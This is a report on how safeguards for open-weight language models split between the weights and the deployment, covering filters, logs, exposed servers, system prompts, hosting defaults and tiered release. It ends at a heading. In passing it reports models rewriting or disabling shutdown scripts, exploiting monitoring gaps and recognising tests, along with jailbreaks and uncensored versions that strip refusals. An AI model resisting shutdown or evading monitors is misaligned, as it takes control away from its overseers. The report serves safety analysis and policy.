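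Logs help with attacks that no single check can stop. If 2% of unsafe requests get past both the model and the filter, an attacker who tries fifty wordings has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. If 10% get through, the chance is more than 99%. A deployer who watches the log and suspends the account after ten attempts lowers these chances to 18% and 65%.

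An agent's log should record each tool call and its result as well as the conversation, and the agent should not have permission to edit the log. Fangcun AI found that V4.1 Flash could exploit gaps in monitoring. Logs also contain whatever customers typed, so keeping them creates a privacy risk.

If one deployer of an open-weight model discovers a new jailbreak in its logs, the others learn of it only if somebody tells them.

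### Checking each tool call

Deployers can also put a guard between the agent and its tools. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with adding safety instructions to the system prompt. Most of the team works at Vectara, which sells an agent platform. The benchmark has 81 tools and 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. In 182 of them, the team altered what the tools returned, for example by inserting malicious instructions or leaving out data.

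The guardrails checked each proposed call before it ran. One looked for missing or invalid details, another for a necessary step that the agent had skipped, and a third for irrelevant or repeated calls. If a check failed, the software sent the agent a description of the problem and let it try again, up to twice. After that, it blocked the call, alerted a person and sent them the full history.

Safety instructions barely changed the strongest models' scores. On a 100-point scale, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 0.4 points, Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.3, and GPT-5.2 Pro lost 0.3. The guardrails raised the scores of all six models, by between 2.8 and 7.7 points. With guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without them, and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed.

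The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 gained the most from the guardrails, at 7.7 points. But a paragraph of safety instructions alone had given it 5.5 points, so the far more elaborate guardrails were only 2.2 points better. A deployer with a weaker open-weight model might reasonably start with the instructions.

The scores measure whether agents called the right tools in the right order and reported the results accurately. They cover accidents, such as cancelling an order without checking that the customer is eligible, but not whether an agent would refuse a malicious task. All three guardrails ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a capable closed model that also helped write the scenarios and judged the results. Some of the gain may therefore come from adding a second strong model and giving the agent more attempts. A deployer who used a small open-weight guard instead might gain less.

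### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

The most recent comparison concerns V4 Pro 0813, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in August 2026. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test it. Concordia AI says that the fee was agreed in advance and that DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports 36 evaluations, of which 16 covered dangerous capabilities, 13 the model's behaviour and 7 its resistance to attack. The tests were black-box, meaning that Concordia AI sent requests through an interface and did not examine or alter the weights. The results without guardrails therefore approximate how an unmodified download would behave, but not how a retrained copy would.

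In one test, the model worked on a task in an environment with a script that would shut the model down. It rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

The published accounts are vague about what the guardrails were, which a deployer would want to know. Concordia AI's summary refers to a "guarded API". ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes filters on the provider's side. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, attributes the filters to DeepSeek and points out that the summary omits the number of cases, the prompts and the agent's permissions. A filter on replies, a block on certain tool calls or an extra instruction could each have lowered the rate.

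An instruction can greatly change the results of this kind of test. According to AsiaOne, Fangcun AI found that V4.1 Flash disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was near, but in only 2% when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Although that was a different model in a different test, it means that nobody can attribute the fall from 40% to 12% to filtering without knowing what else changed.

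The models in both studies often appeared to detect that they were being tested. Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of V4 Pro's unguarded shutdown runs. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual or treat the script as a puzzle to solve, so the rates are a poor estimate of behaviour in ordinary use.

The jailbreak results show more clearly how much the guardrails contributed. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model's responses, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area of risk. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The smallest gain made up for less than half of the fall. The guardrails may look less effective here than in the R1 tests because those tests used fixed attack templates. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) notes that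 the US research group FAR.AI had already found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

Anyone who downloads V4 Pro starts from the unguarded figures, and DeepSeek's December 2026 release policy reflects this difference by requiring separate approval for hosted and open-weight releases. The model could rewrite the shutdown script only because it had permission to edit the file. A deployer can prevent this with or without a filter by keeping the shutdown control on a separate machine that the agent can't reach, which is simpler than copying DeepSeek's guardrails.

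## What deployers do in practice

Filters, permissions and logs protect people only if a deployer sets them up, and nobody appears to have counted how many deployers of open-weight models do. The indirect evidence comes from internet scans, collections of system prompts, a general security survey and hosting companies' documentation. It shows that some deployers leave their models unprotected, and it gives little reason to assume that most deployers replace the provider's safeguards that aren't released with the weights.

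### Scans of exposed servers

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on a user's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Anyone who finds an exposed server can often use the model without a password.

The largest study of these servers is *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Working with Censys, a company that scans the internet, SentinelLABS recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Far fewer were running at any one time. About 36% of the hosts appeared in only one observation, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times produced nearly 76% of all observations. *Silent Brothers* puts the persistent core at about 23,000 hosts.

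Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a still smaller count of 21,100 hosts on a single day in September 2025. More than half were in one part of Amazon's network, and most of those ran dozens of unrelated services. Censys suspected that many were honeypots, decoy servers that security teams set up to study attackers. Excluding the suspicious hosts left about 10,600, of which about 1,500 answered at least one of two test messages. *Silent Brothers* doesn't mention honeypots, so its total may include some.

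The 2026 study's best-known figure, that 7.5% of system prompts could enable harm, comes from a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026), not from SentinelLABS's own write-up. The researchers could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models they observed and judged 7.5% of those to be potentially harmful, so they identified such prompts for about 2% of all the models. The true share could be higher, since they couldn't read the rest. Reuters doesn't explain how they judged the prompts they read.

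In the clearest cases, SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, using standard "uncensored" templates that explicitly remove safety guardrails. The true number could be higher, because the team saw only the prompts that servers revealed in their responses. Using such a template doesn't prove harmful intent, since someone running a model alone may be tired of false refusals.

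Missing access control looks like a much more common problem than hostile prompts. For *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), researchers sent requests to exposed Ollama services without logging in. In a sample of 384, the services listed their models 75% of the time and responded to requests for text 57% of the time. A stranger with this access can query the model directly instead of using a jailbreak to get past the owner's website.

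The danger grows if the model can use tools. Over 48% of the hosts in *Silent Brothers* reported supporting tool calls, and SentinelLABS rates tools combined with weak access control as the most severe risk it found. An outsider might ask an assistant connected to a company's files for any passwords or access keys in them. But the 48% figure doesn't show how many owners had connected anything worth attacking.

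### What the scans miss

A scan can't detect an Ollama installation that keeps the default setting, or a model that a company runs inside its own network. Most careful deployers probably run their models in one of these two ways. Some of the hosts a scan does detect are online by accident, and their owners are presumably less careful than average about other things too. So the results can't be extended to open-weight deployers in general.

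Scans also miss safeguards that run outside the model server. The cleaning company's website might use separate software to add a system prompt to each request and check each reply with a guard model. Someone scanning the model server would see neither and might conclude that the company had no safeguards. But if the server were open to the internet, an attacker could bypass both by sending requests straight to it.

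Censys sent each model two test messages, one of which asked it to repeat its prompt. Many replies were stock introductions, such as DeepSeek-R1 giving its name and maker, and several common replies said that the conversation had only just started. One model quoted a prompt that told it only to be a helpful assistant. Another recited a prompt in the style of ChatGPT's, which included an instruction to refuse disallowed content. The replies are weak evidence that many hosts had a trivial system prompt or none, because models can conceal a prompt or invent one.

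### What companies put in their system prompts

Much more is known about the prompts of commercial products. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) studied 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, taken between 17 June and 11 July 2026 from four public collections that volunteers maintain. Vendors had published 31 of the prompts themselves. The other 376 were leaks or reconstructions, often obtained by getting a product to output its instructions. Without near-duplicates, the set contained about 370 prompts.

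A simple program split each prompt into paragraph-sized blocks and assigned each block to the category whose typical words it matched best.

| Subject of the block | Share of all words |
|---|---|
| Tools and protocols | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal matters and copyright | 2.1% |
| Distrust of instructions in outside text | 0.2% |
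| Other | 11.7% |

The most forceful instructions had a similar emphasis. Among lines with words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 concerned tool use and 56 concerned harmful content.

These proportions are rough. In a check of 48 blocks, the program's label was right for 35, including four of the six it had labelled as safety policy. The program also gave each block only one label, so a safety rule inside a paragraph about file editing counted as tool text.

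The prompts average about 4,100 words, so the 5.4% devoted to safety is about 220 words, several times the length of Mistral's old four-sentence safety prompt. The prompts' content varies widely by product. More than 80% of the text in prompts for coding agents concerned tools, while the safety language was mostly in prompts for chat assistants.

Patsakis and colleagues also compared published and leaked prompts for five of Anthropic's Claude models. The published versions averaged 3,080 words, 34.5% of them about safety, while the leaked versions averaged 20,215 words, 8.9% of them about safety. On those averages, the leaked prompts had more safety text, roughly 1,800 words against 1,060, but it made up a smaller share because the leaked files also contained thousands of words of instructions for tools. Four of the five leaked files included at least three-quarters of the published wording,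 which suggests that those leaks were fairly accurate. No other vendor in the collections publishes enough for the same comparison.

Most of these prompts come from hosted commercial products, and just over half of the files are from Anthropic or OpenAI. Such companies can include little about safety in a prompt because they also train the model and run filters around it. Someone who imitates one of these prompts for an open-weight model gets detailed instructions for tools but none of the original product's other protections. Companies do reuse each other's text. For example, half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy also appear in the prompt for Cline, another coding assistant.

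Even commercial vendors have weak defences against hijacking. In a subset with one prompt per vendor and product type, 35 of the 62 vendors used at least one technique against malicious instructions. Most of those 35 only told the model not to reveal its prompt, which evidently didn't work for the many whose prompts leaked.

### How many deployers use filters

No survey or study of public code seems to report what share of organisations running open-weight models use a guard model. The nearest figure is in Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Darktrace, which sells security products, asked organisations which controls they had adopted against the risks of generative AI, open-weight or not.

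| Control | Organisations using it |
|---|---|
| Rules on who may use AI tools | 60% |
| Tools that prevent data loss | 54% |
| Monitoring of models | 42% |
| Limiting use to self-hosted tools or models | 41% |
| Filtering of prompts, or other input and output controls | 34% |
| No controls | 4% |

Almost all the organisations had some form of control, but only about a third (34%) had filters of any kind. 41% restricted staff to self-hosted tools, which means that many organisations treat self-hosting as a safeguard in itself. Self-hosting protects data from an outside provider, but it also removes the provider's filters. Since only 34% had filters, at least 7% of the organisations had restricted staff to self-hosted tools without filtering what went in or came out.

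A survey of which safeguards people favour would probably overstate what most companies have installed. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with security staff about their use of language models. Nearly all recommended giving the model relevant documents to answer from, to reduce invented facts, but only one reported doing it. Some recommended running models on the organisation's own machines to prevent data leaks, but relied on commercial cloud models themselves. Security professionals ought to be among the more diligent deployers, so most other companies probably have similar gaps.

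A shortage of technology doesn't explain the gap. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they run, and found that major providers already used the underlying technology for fifteen of them. That count reflects what commercial providers offer. Ansari treats models run on local hardware as a gap in coverage, and concludes that the measures are ready only where the deployer cooperates.

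### Hosting companies' defaults

For deployers who use a hosting company, its default settings determine whether their requests pass through a filter.

Microsoft's Azure cloud service turns filters on by default for language models that it hosts and charges for by usage. The filters check prompts and replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, they block anything of medium severity or above, and customers can switch them off. None of the categories covers scientific fraud, one of the areas where Bugaud found refusal training weakest.

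The same model can also lose its filter without anyone choosing to remove it. Microsoft explains in its model catalogue that a customer who runs the model on a rented Azure machine, rather than using the hosted version, has to connect the filter separately. A customer who uses the hosted version but calls it through a different programming interface also loses the default filter. For two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models that accept images, Microsoft notes that the filters check the text but not the images.

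Other hosts leave filtering to the customer. Fireworks AI adds no restrictions beyond those the developers trained into the models, according to its *Can safety filters or content restrictions be disabled on text generation models?* On Amazon's Bedrock service, customers create their own guardrail and name it in their requests, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes a feature Amazon has been testing that applies guardrails to all of an organisation's requests, which would prevent a single team from forgetting them.

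Together AI's *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a filter that customers could switch on by adding one setting to a request. Meta's own Llama service has a separate moderation function, described in *Moderations*, so the customer's software has to send the text there and act on the result. Of these five companies, only Microsoft describes a filter that is on by default.

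Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 29 providers on one Chinese platform, 23 of which offered DeepSeek's V3 or R1. The paper lists "safety wrappers" among the things that differ between providers of the same model. But its formal description of a service, which covers matters such as price, speed, reliability and how much text the model accepts, has no entry for filters. Deployers can compare hosts' prices in minutes but will struggle to find out whether a new host filters anything.

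### Why deployers leave safeguards out

Deployers' own explanations are hard to find, so the reasons below are mostly inferences from what safeguards cost and how people run their models.

Limited hardware constrains small deployers. In *Silent Brothers*, the most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compressed versions stored each parameter in about four bits to save memory. At that precision, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 4 GB. The version of Llama Guard that Together AI offered in 2023 had 7 billion parameters and would need nearly as much additional memory. A guard with 0.8 billion parameters, such as the smaller HaloGuard, would need only about 0.4 GB and would add about 10% to the computation needed to read a message. Limited hardware is therefore a better reason to skip a large guard than to run no guard at all. Hosted services pass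 the expense on to customers. Microsoft may charge separately for filtering, and when the filter blocks something, the customer pays for both the check and the call to the model.

Filters can also annoy customers. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails*, tested several commercial products and found that stronger security often made a system less useful. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails and has no obvious reason to exaggerate this drawback. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) also lists more false refusals and extra computation as disadvantages of adding a guard. A company notices these problems immediately but may never notice the benefit, because some customers will complain if the filter blocks harmless messages, while nobody will report the harmful ones it stopped.

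Some companies lack the expertise for safety work or haven't decided who should do it. A guard model takes effort to connect and test, while Ollama runs a model with almost no setup. In Darktrace's survey, only 37% of organisations had a formal policy on the safe use of AI, down from 45% a year earlier. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, attributes the spread of open-weight models to lower costs, privacy and control, and argues that many organisations neglect the risks. A company that chose self-hosting for privacy may well feel it has already dealt with safety.

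Other deployers may not know that a safeguard is missing. Suppose a company tries R1 in DeepSeek's own service, likes it and downloads the weights. It would lose the service's filter and would be unlikely to notice in ordinary use. Converting a model to another format can also remove its default system prompt, which is just as easy to miss. *Unlocking the Weights*, published by the law firm Cooley in August 2026, warns businesses that self-hosted models may lack the contractual and technical protections of a hosted service, and advises them to add human review and their own safeguards. Nobody has measured how many deployers make this mistake, but any of them can check for it by sending the same few hundred test messages to the hosted service and their own copy and comparing the responses.

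## Which risks each layer can address

Many deployers leave out filters, so a safeguard's value depends heavily on who runs the model. The table applies the evidence so far to the four situations described at the start.

| Situation | Weight-level safeguards | Deployment-level safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Honest deployer, ordinary users | Provide a sensible default | Fit the product and catch mistakes |
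| Honest deployer, hostile user | Stop many plain requests but fewer jailbreaks | Do much of the work, through filters, tool limits and account bans |
| Careless deployer | Provide most of the protection, unless fine-tuning weakens it | Help only if a host or chat template turns them on by default |
| Deployer who intends harm | Help only if the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguard survives retraining | Do nothing |

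### Deployers and users who intend harm

Only three things can help against a deployer who intends harm: a model that lacks the capability, safeguards that survive modification, or a developer's decision not to publish the weights. The first two are currently weak. Someone who already has the right text may be able to reverse even data filtering, the most durable weight-level method, for under $100.

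Often somebody else has already removed a model's refusals. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, altered to no longer refuse requests, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because these models take powerful hardware to run and retrain.

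Some models need little alteration to get past their safeguards. Anthropic tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which can build working cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, offers Claude only as a hosted service, so the difference may reflect the system around the model as well as its training.

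An honest deployer can block a hostile user on its own website, but that person can then download the model and run it without a filter. The cleaning company's filter stops its own assistant from helping someone gas a flatmate, but whether that prevents the attack depends on how much trouble the attacker will take to get help elsewhere. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that bad actors may not know a less guarded model exists, and that switching from a closed model to an open one can be relatively hard. Filters in popular products can therefore deter casual misuse even when unguarded copies are available.

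Neither layer can reliably label AI-generated text and images. A hosted service can add a hidden watermark to everything it produces, but Tse and colleagues note that people can run open-weight models without one, and can use fine-tuning to remove a watermark built into the weights. Honest deployers can label their output, but text or images without a label may still be AI-generated.

### Rules that depend on the setting

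Rules that make sense only for a particular product belong mainly in the deployment, because one default can't suit everyone. A homework app and a poison-control line, for example, need different rules. Similarly, a security team needs a working example of an attack to test its own fix, but a stranger asking for the same code may want to use it in an attack.

*開放權重之爭* (knightmare, 2026), a Chinese-language blog post on the dispute over open weights, describes an example from security work. Hugging Face reportedly turned to an open Z.AI model while investigating a security incident because the guardrails on commercial models could not distinguish its legitimate defence from an attack.

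*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) explains why better training can't fully prevent a model from being used for phishing. A phishing email is usually an ordinary email about an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment that comes with it. The model that writes the email never sees that part. To make the model refuse all phishing, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails, which would also block honest marketing.

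Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful in every context. Rules against such material belong in the weights. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, then withdrew the example because a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. They still think a blanket refusal to produce nudes can be worthwhile, because it inconveniences honest users much less than a refusal to write emails would. A context-dependent rule can therefore also go in the weights if few people need what it forbids.

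### What a partly adopted safeguard is worth

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 40% of a set of harmful test requests, and a deployment-level safeguard cuts that to 12%. (Concordia AI found the same two rates in V4 Pro's shutdown test.) If a share *a* of copies have the safeguard, the average unsafe rate, in per cent, is:

12a + 40(1 − a) = 40 − 28a

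If half the copies have the filter, the average is 26%, a gain of 14 percentage points. Changing the weights to improve every copy by 14 points would give the same average. At 34% adoption, the share of organisations with filters in Darktrace's survey, the filter's gain is only 9.5 points. A modest improvement in the weights can therefore help as much as a strong filter that many deployers never install.

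A developer can also do both. If the weight-level change lowers the rate of unsafe replies to 26% in every copy, and the filter still stops 70% of those replies, the rate falls to 7.8% in copies with the filter. If half the copies have the filter, the average across all copies is 16.9%.

Some copies get more use than others, so *a* should be the share of requests that reach a guarded copy. One large hosting company that turns on a filter by default could raise *a* more than thousands of hobbyists who guard their own copies.

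The average also holds only if harmful requests are spread evenly across copies. This is reasonable for accidents, because a worried customer doesn't choose a shop by its filter, but someone planning serious harm does look for a shop without one. Even if 99% of copies had the safeguard, making the average 12.3%, that person could pick one of the others and get an unsafe reply 40% of the time.

The weight-level change would limit that person to a 26% chance of an unsafe reply per attempt, if it survived tampering. Even then, five independent attempts would give a 78% chance of at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.74⁵), compared with 92% for the unguarded copy. The risk of severe misuse depends on what the most permissive available copy can do. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging a release by the capability a well-resourced group could extract through fine-tuning, rather than by how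 the original behaves.

These test rates also differ from rates of harm. A test set may consist entirely of harmful requests, whereas the cleaning company in the earlier example received 20 in 10,000 messages. A gain of 14 points would prevent about three unsafe replies a month there, and most of those would probably not have led to an injury, because a reply has to be accurate and somebody has to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a would-be bioterrorist also has to obtain materials, grow the pathogen without getting infected, and find a way to spread it. But one successful attack could outweigh thousands of unsafe replies that harm nobody, and an average of test results would not reveal this.

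### The case for putting more in the weights

Stephen Casper of MIT, first author of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, works on safeguards that are harder to remove. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper calls open-weight models perhaps the most important place to apply that research. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also call on developers to build safeguards into the model itself.

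The main argument for weight-level safeguards is that they reach deployers who never read the model card and people who run a model alone, where nobody else can watch. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an introduction for people in biosecurity policy, stresses that if somebody used a local model to plan a biological attack, there would typically be no way to know.

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release or make deployers install a fix, so preventing flaws during training matters more than it would for a hosted model. Tse and colleagues add that when a large share of products is built on a few base models, a flaw in one of those models can cause many products to fail in the same way.

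Weight-level safeguards can shape how a model tends to behave as well as what it knows. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes research on "alignment pretraining", which adds documents about AI systems behaving well to the pre-training text. This reduced a measure of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what people intend) from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of pre-training gave most of the benefit, so a developer might not have to retrain a model from scratch. The post cautions that such methods are at an early stage and researchers have tested them only at fairly small scale.

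These safeguards don't yet withstand a determined attacker. Casper acknowledges in a talk that current defences fail after dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how effective safeguards for open-weight models will ultimately be. Özcan and colleagues concede that the methods they recommend are at an early stage and technically demanding. This is a strong objection to relying on the safeguards against severe misuse, but a weak one for careless deployers, who aren't trying to remove them.

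If the developer makes the model too cautious, every copy will be too cautious, and the developer can't recall them. Some deployers will then look for an uncensored version, which may have lost the useful refusals along with the excessive ones.

### The case for putting more in the deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse "must primarily be located outside models". These defences include the deployer's own filters, but also tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A model that has to judge requests without context will allow some misuse and refuse some innocent requests.

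*Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), a post on the personal blog EHO Musings, makes a similar case from software security. It argues that training can make a model less inclined to cross a line, but only the surrounding system can make crossing it impossible, by controlling the model's tools, access and authority. It quotes an OpenAI finding that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the production version of ChatGPT's surrounding software and system prompt. This reduction is far larger than the effect the system prompt studies found, but it reflects the prompt and the rest of the software combined.

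Deployers can also change their safeguards quickly. If the cleaning company withdraws a product, it can edit its system prompt and filter policy the same day, without waiting for a new model.

Another argument concerns whose values the model follows. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released an open-weight model called Inkling in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that the people doing the work know best what AI should do, so they should be able to shape their models directly. Every model carries its makers' assumptions, and open weights let others inspect and revise them. For example, DeepSeek's filter policy includes standards on local policies and earthquake predictions that may suit other countries poorly. This argument supports adjustable defaults more than leaving safety out of the weights, and Thinking Machines Lab itself tests for dangerous capabilities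 before release.

Cullen's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that many safeguards belong in the system or its setting. But it objects to ruling out intervening in the model, because the right place to intervene depends on the risk. This is hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor do say that training models to refuse isn't useless.

A stronger objection is that deployment-level safeguards protect nobody until someone installs them, as the exposed Ollama servers show. EHO Musings acknowledges this in describing open weights as having no deployment controls. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that defences outside the model place a large burden on the rest of society. For instance, everyone has to learn to doubt realistic images, including people who never use AI.

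Their biological example is also dated. They argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the practical steps were the hard part. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues cited a report from the research organisation RAND that language models were rapidly approaching expert-level performance in biology. Both sources that Özcan and colleagues cite on the subject still found that attackers would need substantial expertise of their own. But what the weights contain matters more as models get better at helping with the practical steps.

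### Comparing a release with what already exists

If a dangerous capability is already free to download, withholding another model that has it protects few people and deprives honest users of its benefits. This is the argument for judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this approach. In work published in 2024, they and their collaborators found that open models added little risk in automated detection of software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in non-consensual intimate imagery.

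OpenAI relied on the comparison for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave more weight to how the model differed from existing technology than it had in earlier releases, because it could do little after publishing the weights. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks and compared it with models including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss posed no greater danger than existing models, and released it.

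Petropoulos and colleagues call this baseline a "moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Each model then becomes part of the baseline for the next release. If each new model adds 5% to the risk from the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the risk more than doubles after 15 releases (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08).

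*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to justify each open release by comparison with the last. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly warns that shifting baselines could hide a rise in total risk.

A developer can partly solve this by reporting its model's risk against two baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Comparison with the first shows how much total risk has risen, and comparison with the second shows how much of that rise a particular release would cause. A developer needs the second comparison to decide whether withholding its model would help, but regulators and other developers need the first to notice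 that many small increases have added up.

Marginal risk also depends on the kind of harm. Williams and colleagues discuss companies that might weaken their safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, but their reasoning applies to releases too. A second model that gives bad health advice can do more damage by reaching more people, even if an equally bad one already exists. For misuse, a second model adds no risk only if attackers know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold because models have different strengths.

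They also note that companies often lack the information to judge a competitor's model. Open weights make this easier because a developer can download the competitor's model and test it under the same conditions as its own. Even so, Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Thinking Machines Lab treats a finding that its model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities as "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing capabilities easier to misuse.

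### Releasing in tiers

When neither layer can make an open release safe enough, the developer can withhold the weights and so keep control over deployment. Several proposals aim to limit this to the models that need it.

Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open. For models above a defined risk threshold, a developer might let only verified researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to its medical data. Others could run experiments in a sandbox without obtaining the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

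*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulators or independent institutes assign each AI system to an access tier. Models for learning would be open to everyone, users of research models would have to provide more identification as the models became more capable, and the public could not download frontier models. Each system would be scored from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest score would determine the tier, so a powerful agent would not qualify for open release even if it were labeled an educational tool.

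Tse and colleagues divide release decisions into green, yellow and red zones. A model qualifies for full release, the green zone, only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after someone strips its safeguards. In the yellow zone, developers restrict or stage access, and in the red zone they suspend release. This rule directly addresses the malicious deployer because it assumes the removable safeguards are gone.

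If one approved researcher leaks a downloaded copy of a restricted model, the model is effectively open. Sandboxes reduce this risk. Toh and Jain admit that their plan for restricted access would concentrate capability in fewer hands and that some developers would publish anyway. They expect the plan to make the spread of frontier models slower and more expensive, not to stop it.

Delaying a model's wide release can still help if defenders use the time. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. By September, Fasano and colleagues were describing GLM-5.3 as a widely available model with similarly strong abilities to build cyberattacks, so withholding Mythos Preview had given defenders a head start of about five months.

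## Who is responsible when a safeguard is missing

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, several organisations share the work of making a product safe, and each can assume that another has done it. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes in his post *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es, 2026) that people should answer for the choices they controlled, and that several may answer for the same incident if each could have prevented it.

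For most layers, it is clear who controls the safeguard and is therefore responsible if it is missing. The model developer controls the training data, the refusal training, the tests, the documentation and the decision to publish. A site that distributes the weights controls the information it posts about a model's origin, which files it checks and what access limits it enforces. Someone who fine-tunes or converts the model controls whether it keeps its refusals and chat template. The deployer controls the system prompt, the filter, the tools and the logs, although a hosting company may control some of these. End users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

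Buytaert bases the rule on experience with Drupal, whose code anyone can copy and change. The owner of a fraudulent website built with Drupal is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws. Its team keeps a flaw private while preparing a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. An open-weight developer could treat a newly discovered jailbreak the same way. Deployers would find the fix harder to adopt, though, because they would have to test the new weights before switching.

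### What only the developer could have prevented

Buytaert counts earlier choices when assigning responsibility, and only the developer chooses to publish the weights. If responsibility belonged to whoever had control at the moment of harm, a developer could escape it by publishing.

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer switch the model off for everyone. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) shows what is lost with an example involving closed models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its Claude models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. If someone retrains a copy of an open-weight model at home to help with an attack, no honest deployer shares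 the responsibility, and the developer's last chance to prevent the harm was before release.

Buytaert supports open weights, but he would let a government block a release only if there were clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving access elsewhere. He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or comparable systemic harm, which excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but he thought there would eventually be one.

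Like any comparison with what already exists, his test can let each release pass while the total risk grows. It also covers only whether a government should step in. A developer whose model is far from catastrophic can still be careless, for instance by skipping refusal training, and by Buytaert's own principle it should be held responsible for that.

### What the deployer was not told

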